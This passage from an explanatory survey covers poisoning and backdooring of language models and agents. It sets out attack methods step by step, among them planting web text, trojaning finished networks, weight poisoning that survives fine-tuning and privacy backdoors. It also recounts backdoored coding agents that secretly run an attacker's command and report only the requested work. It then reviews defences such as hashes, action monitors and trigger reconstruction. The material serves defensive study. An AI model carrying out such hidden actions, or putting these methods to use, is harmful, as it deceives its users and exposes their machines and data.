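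Glarou and Jaggi then used some of the discarded documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text, taking one such step after every 50 ordinary training steps. An attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many. The model also became somewhat worse at biology, the most closely related subject, but much less so than at medicine. With longer fine-tuning, the method lost its advantage on medical questions over a more precise kind of filtering.

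*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes that more precise method, which removes individual medical tokens instead of whole documents. It reduced medical knowledge as much as document filtering did, with less harm to knowledge of biology. After token filtering, the largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both effects grew with model size, which is encouraging for developers of larger models. The filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions, so a developer can combine filtering with refusal training.

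Any filter depends on finding the dangerous material, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) points out that good labels are hard to get for a dataset of this size. It describes an alternative in which the developer steers the unwanted knowledge into particular weights during training and then deletes those weights. This can work even when the developer has identified only half of the harmful examples.

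Developers have begun to remove dangerous data from the training of models they release. In October 2026, Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing its weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%. But *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) says that the new model has the same base as its predecessor and differs mainly in its later training. The released weights therefore probably still contained whatever the base had learned about hacking in pre-training.

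## Text planted on the public web

Anyone who can publish a web page, edit an online encyclopedia or leave a comment can try to plant text in a model's pre-training data without seeing the model, though the developer may discard the text before training begins. Planted text is harder to find than dangerous knowledge because the attacker chooses what the text looks like, while a developer filtering out dangerous knowledge knows roughly what to look for.

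### How planted text gets into a dataset

Research on poisoning used to assume that an attacker could alter the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to do so in practice, both of which exploit a delay in how datasets are assembled.

One attack targets large image datasets. Many of these are only lists of web addresses with captions, because the images would be too expensive or legally risky to distribute, so each developer downloads them separately. Some of the addresses belong to domains whose owners have stopped paying for them. Anyone can buy such a domain and put a different image there, while the old caption stays in the list. An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets with hundreds of millions of images, for $60. Older datasets were more exposed. In PubFig,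 a 2010 collection of face images, expired domains had hosted 6.5% of the data. COYO-700M was vulnerable even on the day it was released, because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some domains had already lapsed.

Carlini and colleagues bought several of these domains and served error messages instead of images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also trained an image model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. The replacements made the model mislabel a chosen picture in 60% of attempts. They found no evidence that anyone had used the attack for real.

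The second way is to edit a Wikipedia article just before it is copied into one of the periodic snapshots that developers train on. Editors undo most vandalism quickly, but a snapshot keeps whatever the article said when it was copied, and the timing was predictable. Carlini and colleagues estimated, without making any edits, that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles this way. They acknowledged that limits on editing and blocks on suspicious addresses would probably have kept a real attacker well below that. Of the 35 other language editions they checked, 22 were easier to poison than the English one.

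Maintainers of six image datasets have since published a cryptographic hash of every image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. Carlini and colleagues also added a hash check to the most popular download tool. The check stops the attack completely, but it also rejects images that have been altered harmlessly. Of 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those still matched their hashes. A strict check would discard all the others, although most had presumably just been resized or saved in another format. Three datasets released after the paper's first version had no hashes.

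Carlini and colleagues proposed that Wikipedia copy articles into its snapshots in random order, or delay each snapshot so that it includes trusted editors' corrections. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the vulnerability.

Neither remedy helps with ordinary web pages, which supply most pre-training text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a comment planted on someone else's page would reach a training set. They didn't post anything on real sites. They took archived pages from Common Crawl, replaced existing comments with their own text, and ran the pages through the filters for Dolma 3, a public dataset. The estimate has three factors:

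0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

Only 3.4% of pages had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those were on pages that passed the filters for format, language and quality. To get 250 documents into the dataset, an attacker would therefore need about 190,000 attempts, which automated posting could manage. The estimate could be too high or too low. It counts pages without comments as failed attempts, though an attacker could skip them. But many sites may block automated posts in ways that an archived page doesn't show, and commercial developers use other filters. Advertisements, another way to put text on other people's pages, were useless for this purpose because Common Crawl's copies don't include their content.

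### A near-constant number of documents

Researchers had usually described the amount of poisoned data as a share of the training data, often 0.1%. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, that would be 10 billion poisoned tokens, far more than most attackers could plant. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the amount of poison has to grow with the dataset.

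They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They used about 20 tokens of training data per weight, and also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured the attack's success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, a measure of how improbable a text is. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was visibly garbled.

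With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250, it worked at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. As a share of the smallest and largest training sets, that is

420,000 / 6 billion = 0.007%

420,000 / 260 billion = 0.00016%

The largest set diluted the poison 43 times as much, with no visible effect on the attack.

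Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution. Another, simpler reason is probably that clean documents don't contain the trigger, so they do little to counteract the poison. Hilel and colleagues gave a similar explanation for their poisoned chatbot ratings. As with the ratings, the result may not carry over to subjects that honest authors often write about.

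The main backdoor was also nearly harmless, since it only made the model output gibberish when someone entered a particular phrase. Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, tells business readers that fewer than 300 poisoned files can "mislead" a language model, which suggests a worse effect than the experiment showed.

Souly and colleagues also tested other behaviors on a smaller scale. They resumed training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, across poison shares from 0.1% to 5%. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. This backdoor is much more dangerous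 than one that produces gibberish, but the attacker needs access to the fine-tuning data, which the author of a web page normally doesn't have.

The number 250 is not a general threshold. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights to slip a malicious action into its work as a coding agent. (An agent is a model that carries out tasks by running commands and using other software.) Across 161 runs, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and took hold regularly only from about 1,000. The share of examples that were poisoned had no clear effect on whether the backdoor took hold, but it did affect whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When no more than half the examples were poisoned, 31 of 36 backdoored models misfired on at most 2% of inputs without the trigger, compared with 7 of 27 when most were poisoned.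 An attacker may therefore need enough poisoned examples for the backdoor to work, while keeping their share low enough for it to go unnoticed.

### Backdoors that survive later training

Souly and colleagues tested their pre-trained models before any of the training that turns a model into a chatbot, so they couldn't tell whether the backdoor would remain in a model released to the public.

An experiment by Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), reported in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, suggested that behaviors planted through pre-training data can survive later fine-tuning. They poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data of models with up to 7 billion weights, then fine-tuned the models on clean example answers and clean preferences. Three of the four planted behaviors survived: producing gibberish, revealing the text of a private prompt, and favoring one product or false claim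 over another. Gibberish survived even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. The fourth, complying with harmful requests, didn't measurably survive.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues showed that planted text can also create a backdoor that makes an agent run a command that would let an outsider take control of the user's computer. They trained models of the Qwen3 design from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which up to 0.1% was poison. They then put the models through three rounds of clean training: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference tuning with DPO, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

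The paper's main result is an attack success rate of 92.7% for the largest model. Hu and colleagues wrote 995 requests containing the trigger and had the model answer each one 32 times. They counted a request as a success if at least one of the 32 answers contained the malicious command. A single answer contained it 50.9% of the time.

| Weights | At least one hit in 32 answers | Single answer |
|---|---|---|
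| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |

These are averages over three training runs. If every answer had an independent 50.9% chance of containing the command, practically every request would have produced it at least once in 32 attempts. But 7.3% of requests never did, so the backdoor must have been reliable on some requests and nearly absent on others. Hu and colleagues argue that the first column is the right measure, because a deployed agent will encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. That is reasonable for an attacker who is content to break into any one of many computers, but the second column is a better measure of the risk of a single request.

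The trigger in the table is a company's name inside a file path, which the victim's own request may well contain. Hu and colleagues also tried a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to secretly insert into the agent's input. With the rare characters, the largest model produced the command in at least one answer for only 10.5% of requests, and in 1.8% of individual answers.

How the poison was written mattered even more. Some of it demonstrated the behavior in sample conversations where an assistant saw the trigger and issued the command, and the rest described the behavior in ordinary-looking documents that stated the connection as fact. All the figures so far come from descriptions. For the largest model with the file-path trigger, descriptions reached 92.7% and demonstrations only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a way of responding, which later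 training overwrites, while descriptions teach a belief, which training on unrelated tasks never corrects. They didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits the results.

The effect of model size is less settled than the table suggests. Hu and colleagues trained all three of their models on the same amount of poison, so the larger ones must have learned the planted behavior better or kept more of it. Graf and colleagues found the opposite. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights to prefer one brand to another, then fine-tuned them on clean data. The smallest model kept about 40% of the planted preference, while the two largest kept less than 15%, although they had been trained on more poison in total. The two teams planted different kinds of behavior in models of mostly different sizes, so neither result shows what would happen in a model with hundreds of billions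 of weights.

Hu and colleagues' attack also needed a lot of text, since a share of 0.1% came to roughly 500,000 short documents. At the survival rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for comments, getting that many into a dataset would take nearly 400 million attempts. With 2,500 documents and the rare-character trigger, the largest model produced at least one hit for 1.4% of requests. With 250 documents, no model produced any. This doesn't contradict Souly and colleagues' result, because their documents were about eight times as long and their backdoor was simpler and faced no later training. The runs with less poison were too noisy to show whether the count or the share of poisoned documents determines success. A 1.7-billion-weight model with 50,000 documents reached 20.8%, while models of the same size with ten times as many averaged 4.0%.

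### When preference tuning switches a backdoor off

Four months earlier, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) had reported a much more reassuring result in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. During supervised fine-tuning, they planted a backdoor that made models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights comply with harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2%) gave the backdoor a success rate above 90%. That rate fell to nearly zero after they trained the models on clean preferences, whether with DPO or with PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that relies on a reward model.

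Sanderson and colleagues argue that this training deactivates the backdoor without removing it. Their evidence is that the backdoor came back when the preference data was poisoned too. With PPO, poisoning either stage alone had almost no effect, but poisoning both worked in the larger models. The evidence is weaker with DPO. Poisoning 1.5% of the preference data alone gave a 92.8% success rate, and splitting the same total between the two stages raised this only to 100%. In another test, a round of clean DPO between the two poisoned stages kept the first backdoor from coming back, so clean preference tuning may sometimes do more than deactivate a backdoor.

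Clean preferences worked here but had almost no effect on Hu and colleagues' backdoor, even though both teams took their preferences from the same public collection, which is used to train models to respond safely to harmful requests. In Hu and colleagues' largest model, the backdoor's success rate was 92.0% before preference tuning and 91.3% after it.

The most likely reason is what the backdoors made the models do. Training a model to prefer safe answers directly counteracts a backdoor that makes it comply with harmful requests, even if the trigger never appears in the preference data. This training has little bearing on which command an agent runs when someone asks for help setting up a server. Zhang and colleagues put all four of their backdoor behaviors through the same training, and only compliance with harmful requests disappeared, which supports this explanation. The comparison is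 imperfect because their triggered models often answered harmful requests with nonsense, so they may have been too weak to learn that behavior in the first place. Zhang and colleagues also cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors planted by fine-tuning survived safety training.

The two studies differ in other ways that could matter. Sanderson and colleagues' clean DPO disabled backdoors planted shortly beforehand with up to 180 demonstrations, while Hu and colleagues' successful attack used around 500,000 descriptions spread through pre-training. Hu and colleagues also counted a single hit in 32 answers as a success, which can reveal a backdoor that a test with one answer per request would miss. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time, so developers can't assume that later training will undo the effects of a poisoned dataset, especially if the poison concerns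 something that training doesn't cover.

### Protesters, artists and advertisers

Most people who openly try to poison AI models are protesting against them. In January 2026, a group launched Poison Fountain, which gives website owners links to faulty code that they can hide in their pages for AI companies' crawlers to collect. The group says on its website that it wants to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). Some of its members reportedly work for large American AI companies. Landymore says it is unclear how many sites will take part, or whether companies will filter the code out.

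The finding about 250 documents is little evidence that such a campaign would work. Those documents trained a model to respond to a phrase that appeared nowhere else in the data. Faulty code meant to make a model worse at programming in general would be mixed with a vast amount of working code, so its effect should depend on its share of the data. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of collateral damage, and if the campaign did work, much of that damage would fall on people who use software written with these models.

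Another group gathers on Reddit, where a forum about poisoning has gained 46,000 followers since January. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that such groups once got the AI summary in the search engine DuckDuckGo to state, falsely, that Donald Trump had died of rabies. In another example, from Wilkowski's *AI poisoning* (2026), Google's AI summaries described a cat that wore a top hat and spoke Cantonese. Both examples are weak evidence of poisoned training, because a search summary draws on pages that the search engine has just found. It can repeat a false claim that no model has trained on, and it can stop as soon as the page disappears. Wilkowski accepts that such manipulation often works, but doubts that it amounts to resistance against the exploitation of creative work.

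Some artists have a narrower aim. They use software that subtly changes their pictures before they post them, so that a model trained on the pictures will be worse at copying their work. An artist may have made most of the pictures that carry their name, so their poison share for that small subject can be very high, which gives them an advantage over someone trying to damage a whole model. Carlini and colleagues also showed that small changes to a huge image dataset can have a specific effect, by replacing 1,000 images. But they attacked a model that recognizes images, and it remains unclear how well the artists' tools work against the models that companies sell. The tools also can't protect pictures that a company has already downloaded.

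Zhang and colleagues suggest that a publisher could use the gibberish backdoor in a similar way, by putting the trigger in its articles so that a chatbot that looked one up would produce nonsense. They also point out that companies have a financial reason to make chatbots recommend their products. This may turn out to be the most common motive, since businesses already pay to influence search results. When the planted text is a favorable product review, poisoning is hard to distinguish from ordinary marketing.

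### Filtering and tracking sources

Developers already filter web text for quality, which removes most planted comments along with most other comments. In Graf and colleagues' test, 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of similar pages with their original comments. The filters evaluated each page as a whole, and the planted comments had little effect on the result.

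Filters for poisoned text work best when the text is strange. Zhang and colleagues expect that a filter for improbable text might catch gibberish but would probably miss plain English promoting a product. Having a language model rephrase web pages before training on them, as some developers do, has a similar weakness. When Graf and colleagues tried this, it removed the gibberish attack but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims, since a good paraphrase preserves meaning.

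If an attack needs a fixed number of documents, a filter also has to be extremely thorough. An attacker who needs 250 documents in the final dataset would have to plant 25,000 to get past a filter that catches 99% of the poison, which is harder but still possible. A filter strict enough to catch nearly everything would probably discard a lot of legitimate text.

Developers who track where text comes from don't have to recognize the poison. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers separate comments from the main text of a page, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and compare copies of a page over time to see what strangers have added. Website owners could help by requiring an account to post. WordPress runs 85% of the pages with comments, so changing its default settings would have a large effect.

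The drawback is that comments and forums contain useful things that people don't write anywhere else. The loss would be worst in languages with little text online, where an attacker can also most easily contribute a noticeable share of the data. Carlini and colleagues raise another possibility, which is to trust a claim or caption only if it appears on many unrelated sites. This would stop a lone attacker with one domain but would be less effective against thousands of Reddit users who have agreed to repeat the same story.

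### Searching for backdoors

Ordinary tests of the finished model don't help a developer who suspects that some poison got through. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored within one percentage point of the clean ones on general benchmarks and almost never produced the malicious command without the trigger.

Pallakonda and colleagues compared several ways to find the backdoor in their agents. Standard safety tests failed to find it, but two other methods succeeded. The simpler one makes the model's output more random than usual, which sometimes causes the model to take the hidden action without the trigger. The other compares the model's weights with those of a clean model trained in the same way. This comparison is possible when the backdoor comes from fine-tuning on a known dataset, but it would be very hard with poisoned web text, because the developer would have to pre-train a second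 model on data known to be clean.

Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors in different amounts and check which ones survive training. This would show how much poison it takes for a backdoor to survive in a real commercial model, which outsiders can only guess at from models with a few billion weights. It wouldn't detect poison planted by anyone else.

Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they run, since a malicious command must be visible at that point, whatever triggered it. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor of this kind. A small classifier screens every action, and a language model reviews those the classifier labels critical. In a test on 10,007 actions, their recommended version caught every malicious one and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones. All the malicious actions were copies of the same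 command, so the test is weak evidence of how well the monitor would detect others. Because the monitor checks only actions, it also can't catch planted behavior such as a false statement or a biased recommendation.

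## Attackers who hold the model but not its training data

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can alter its weights directly and publish the result, whereas someone who plants a web page has to hope that a developer will collect it. But without the model's training data, the attacker could easily damage its existing abilities while teaching it something new. The attacker also doesn't know who will use the altered model or what they will train it on.

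Altered models are common. Harabor, Ye and colleagues report in *Ghost Hunt* that over 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed their refusals. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have millions of downloads. All of them differ from the original weights, so a user can't easily tell whether the uploader changed anything besides the refusals.

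### Building a backdoor without the original data

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, showed how to plant a backdoor using only a finished network. Their main example is a face-recognition network. The attacker wants it to identify anyone whose photo carries a small colored stamp as one particular actor. The method has three steps:

1. **Design the trigger.** The attacker picks the stamp's shape and a neuron in one of the middle layers, then adjusts the pixels inside the shape until the neuron's value is as high as possible.
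2. **Build substitute data.** For each person the network knows, the attacker starts with an average face and adjusts its pixels until the network is confident that it shows that person.
3. **Retrain.** The attacker uses each substitute image twice, once with the correct name and once with the stamp and the actor's name. Only the layers after the chosen neuron change.

The first two steps use gradient descent, as training does, but they change the input and leave the weights alone. If n(x) is the neuron's value for input x and v is the value the attacker wants, each step is

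x(new) = x − η × ∇ₓ(v − n(x))²

The substitute images usually look nothing like the people they represent, but they produce the same strong response in the network as a real photo. This is enough to keep the network accurate while it learns the backdoor.

Attackers design the trigger around a neuron because an arbitrary logo affects many neurons only slightly. With such a logo, retraining would have to enlarge many weights, which would damage normal behavior. Liu and colleagues pick the neuron with the largest total of absolute weights from the previous layer. The trigger raised that neuron's value from 0 to 107, while a randomly chosen neuron stayed at 0.

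Simply training the network further on stamped photos of other people didn't work well. The network learned to misidentify 99% of those people, but only 36% of the people it was originally trained to recognize, because small changes to the weights couldn't override that earlier training.

Liu and colleagues tested the full method on five networks. The success rates below show how often each network gave the attacker's label to inputs containing the trigger. The "original" inputs come from the dataset that accompanied each network, which the researchers used to test the attack but not to carry it out.

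| Network | Accuracy lost on normal inputs | Success on original inputs | Success on other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 2.6 points | 95.5% | 100% |
| Speech recognition | 3 points | 100% | 100% |
| Age recognition | 0.2 points | 100% | 100% |
| Positive or negative sentences | 3.5 points | 90.8% | 88.6% |

The fifth network steered a simulated car. It drove normally until a billboard with the trigger appeared, then turned right and left the road.

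Liu and colleagues ran these attacks on a laptop. They write that the method takes less than a day even for a very complex network, but their timings for face recognition add up to about three and a half days, nearly all of it spent building the substitute images. The other four attacks took between two and seven hours. Even the face recognition attack took far less time than training such a network from scratch.

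An attacker can also make the altered model look better than the original. When Liu and colleagues added a public test dataset to the retraining data, the face network scored 1.6 points higher on that dataset than before, though the backdoor became less reliable. The gain came only from training on the test data, but a user choosing between the models by score would have picked the one with the backdoor.

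### Surviving the next user's training

Many people who download a model fine-tune it, which could erase a backdoor. Liu and colleagues tested a simple case by retraining the last two layers of the age network to recognize gender. The attacker's chosen label no longer existed, but the trigger still disrupted the network's answers.

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, built backdoors specifically to survive fine-tuning of the whole network. They attacked language models that users would train to classify text, for example as positive or negative reviews. Let L_P be the loss on the attacker's poisoned examples, which is low when the backdoor works, and L_FT the loss on the user's data. One step of the user's fine-tuning changes L_P by approximately

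−η × (∇L_P · ∇L_FT)

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If the sum is negative, the user's training raises L_P and weakens the backdoor. Suppose there are two weights, ∇L_P is (2, 1), and ∇L_FT is (−1, 1). The dot product is −2 + 1 = −1, so a step with η = 0.1 raises L_P by about 0.1. If ∇L_FT were (1, −1), the same step would lower L_P by about 0.1, and the user would unknowingly strengthen the backdoor.

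Kurita and colleagues therefore trained the model to minimize

L_P + λ × max(0, −∇L_P · ∇L_FT)

The second term penalizes weights at which the two kinds of training conflict. The attack also uses rare words as triggers and gives each one the average internal representation of words typical of the attacker's chosen class. A user's data seldom contains rare words, so fine-tuning barely changes what the model has learned about them.

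To calculate the penalty, the attacker has to estimate ∇L_FT, the gradient of the user's fine-tuning loss. This requires knowing what task the user will train the model for and having some data for that task, though not necessarily the user's own. In sentiment classification, the trigger still flipped nearly every negative review to positive when the attacker used reviews from a different source. The attack was weaker on spam detection. An attacker who can't guess the task has much less information for estimating the gradient. The experiments don't cover chatbots that users train for many purposes at once.

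Researchers have since questioned whether fine-tuning on clean data is a defense. *Dormant Backdoor*, by Li, Wang and colleagues, describes an attack on pretrained models that uses the user's own fine-tuning to carry out the attack.

### Weights that record the next user's data

An altered model can also endanger the next user's training data. Feng and Tramèr (2024) showed in *Privacy Backdoors* that an attacker can set up some of a model's neurons to store individual training examples during fine-tuning.

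A simple neuron computes max(0, w · x + b), where x is its input, w its weights, and b its bias. If the neuron is active and g is the slope of the loss with respect to its output, one gradient step with learning rate η changes w by −ηgx and b by −ηg. Dividing the first change by the second gives x. For example, if the input is (3, 5) and the bias falls by 0.2, the two weights fall by 0.6 and 1.0. Dividing these by 0.2 gives 3 and 5.

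Normally, later training steps add other inputs to the same weights and make the first one unreadable. Feng and Tramèr's attacker prevents this by making the first update so large that the neuron never becomes active again. An inactive neuron has a gradient of zero, so its weights don't change for the rest of training. With many such neurons, the attacker can capture many examples. Feng and Tramèr recovered images and sentences this way from models based on the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots.

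The attacker reads the stored data by comparing the fine-tuned weights with the ones they published, so a company that keeps its fine-tuned model private is much safer than one that publishes it. It is not completely safe, because Feng and Tramèr also describe attacks that only require sending inputs to the model.

Differential privacy (clipping plus random noise) provably limits how much an attacker can learn. Developers often accept a loose limit because ordinary attacks reveal far less than it allows. Feng and Tramèr's backdoors revealed nearly as much as the limit allowed, so a loose limit gives little protection to someone who fine-tunes a model from an untrusted source.

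### What Goldwasser and colleagues proved

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors cannot be found by any efficient test. "Efficient" has its usual meaning in cryptography, which excludes tests whose running time becomes impractically long as the secret key gets longer.

Their more general result uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can feasibly sign a message, but anyone can check the signature. The attacker adds a hidden signature check to a finished model. If tiny details of the input, such as imperceptible differences in its pixels, form a valid signature, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. A tester who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two models differ. The method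 works for any classifier, doesn't require the training data, and assumes only that secure signatures exist, as much of internet security does.

A person who downloads the model can inspect its weights, though, and might notice a signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues' other result covers this case, but for much simpler networks, in which the first layer is a set of fixed random numbers and training adjusts only the output layer. A malicious developer draws the "random" numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. Finding the pattern is as hard as certain mathematical problems that cryptographers believe no efficient method can solve, so even someone with all the weights and the training data can't tell a model with the pattern from one without it.

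The result rules out a scanner guaranteed to find every backdoor in every kind of network. It doesn't cover deep networks such as language models, and it doesn't apply to someone who alters a downloaded model, because this attacker trains the network from the start. The backdoors that researchers have built in real language models may be much easier to find, because their creators had no proof that they were hidden.

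### Backdoors in coding agents

A backdoor that makes a coding agent run an attacker's commands can come from sources other than web text. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft blog post from November, that attackers can also plant one through poisoned datasets, which other people then train on, or through poisoned checkpoints. The post shares three authors with *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a detailed study of the checkpoint route.

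A coding agent's model depends on a harness, the software that gives it tools and carries out any tool call written in the right format. In Syros and colleagues' attack, the trigger appears in something the agent reads while it works, such as a search result. The model then writes a valid tool call of the attacker's choosing, and the harness carries it out. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to find unfinished items in code. The agent does so but also runs the attacker's command, and its final reply mentions only the search.

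Syros and colleagues fine-tuned open-weight models on recordings of agents at work, some of which they had altered to include the trigger and the malicious call. This planted the backdoor but made the models worse at programming. A short round of reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks then recovered most or all of the lost ability without removing the backdoor.

They tested two models, three harnesses and three malicious actions, which threatened the secrecy, integrity or availability of the user's data. They counted an attack as successful if, when the trigger was present, the model produced the malicious call and the harness accepted it. The highest success rate was 96.2%. The attacker could make the backdoor work across harnesses or only in a chosen one. As with Liu and colleagues' face network, the altered models could score higher than the originals on standard tests, which would encourage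 people to download them.

The backdoor barely worked unless the altered recordings included reasoning in which the model acknowledged the trigger. A user who checks an agent's written reasoning as well as its final reply might notice something odd, at least until attackers find a way to make the backdoor work without such reasoning.

Attackers may be able to plant a backdoor without training the model at all. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) presents Lazarus, a method that edits the weights by hand. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the researchers changed fewer than ten rarely active neurons so that these neurons detected a trigger and forced the model to output the attacker's command. In one example, a change of date activated the backdoor during a routine task. The model otherwise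 behaved normally in standard safety tests.

An attacker who breaks into an account or storage system could use Lazarus on a company's own models, so the danger isn't limited to models from strangers. Microsoft hadn't seen anyone use the method in a real attack.

### A backdoor for less than $100

In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the code-security company Semgrep, showed how cheaply an attacker can poison an open-weight model. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (2026) puts the cost at under $100, and TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) reports that the attack took about an hour. ThreatCluster's *Low cost data poisoning attacks compromise open weight AI*, which summarizes coverage in The Register, says that she used ten training examples and that the backdoor could let an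 outsider run commands on the user's machine.

Ten is far fewer than the 750 poisoned examples that Pallakonda and colleagues' coding agent needed before a backdoor took hold. Other results are closer to Paxton-Fear's. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* cites a 2025 study in which about 20 poisoned samples among 450,000 planted a working backdoor in a code model. The number of examples is a poor measure of how hard this kind of attack is, because the models and hidden behaviors differ, and an attacker who trains their own copy can repeat a few examples many times or raise the learning rate. Even when training takes few resources, the attacker still has to persuade people to use the model and get the trigger into its input.

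### Checking where a model came from

The simplest way to prevent tampering is for the developer to sign a hash of the weight files with a secret key. Users check the signature before they load the model, and the check fails if anyone has changed a single weight since the developer signed. But a signature can't show that the model was safe to begin with. It also doesn't help people who want a modified version, because whoever modified the model can sign it too.

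Microsoft recommends comparing a modified model with the original before deploying any checkpoint and after every update, Pogorelec reports. Ordinary fine-tuning makes small changes to weights throughout the network, while Lazarus makes large changes to a few groups of weights. Advanced AI agents spotted these changes, but reliable detection required the original weights. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a Microsoft researcher, warned that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

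The comparison would probably work less well against *Kerkoporta*, which adds its backdoor through fine-tuning. The changes that create the backdoor are therefore mixed in with those from legitimate training, and someone who publishes the model as "better at coding" has an innocent explanation for all of them.

In *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (July 2026), Semgrep argued that the industry lacks tools to detect tampering reliably and needs independent auditors and provenance standards. The post appeared a few days before news coverage of Paxton-Fear's experiment. Semgrep sells security products and so benefits from such warnings, but Microsoft's researchers reached much the same conclusion about provenance.

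### Reconstructing the trigger

A defender who has the model but no poisoned examples can search for the trigger directly. *Neural Cleanse*, an early defense for classifiers, relies on the fact that making a model assign any photo to a particular class normally takes a large change to the photo, but only a small patch if the model has a backdoor for that class.

For each class, the defender looks for a pattern Δ and a mask m, which determines how much of the image the pattern covers. The search minimizes

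loss(f((1 − m) × x + m × Δ), class) + λ × (size of m)

over a set of clean images x, where f is the model. The defender then checks whether one class needs an unusually small mask. Suppose the mask sizes for seven classes are 20, 90, 95, 100, 105, 110 and 115 pixels. The median is 100, and the median distance from it is 10. *Neural Cleanse* divides each class's distance from the median by 1.4826 times this number and treats a result above 2 as suspicious. The class with the 20-pixel mask scores 80/14.826 ≈ 5.4, and no other class scores above about 1.

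This approach is hard to apply to a chatbot, which has no short list of classes to check. Kurita and colleagues suggested a version for text classifiers, in which the defender inserts each word of the vocabulary into sample texts and looks for rare words that often flip the answer. This test would miss a trigger made of several words that only work together.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) describes a scanner for open-weight language models that relies on poisoned models tending to memorize their poisoned examples. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method detect sleeper agent backdoors* reports that the scanner works without prior knowledge of what the backdoor does, and that it reconstructed working triggers for most of the models trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is encouraging but not conclusive, since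 a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still raise no false alarms on 13 of them about one time in 18.

The scanner looks for fixed triggers, and the researchers acknowledge that attackers may use triggers that depend on context. AISLE describes such a backdoor, triggered by the codebase a file belongs to, so there is no particular phrase for a scanner to recover.

### Removing the backdoor

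A defender who finds a trigger can use it to repair the model. *Neural Cleanse* either prunes the neurons that respond to the reconstructed trigger, by setting their output to zero, or retrains the model on images that carry the trigger but have the correct labels. Both methods depend on reconstructing the trigger well.

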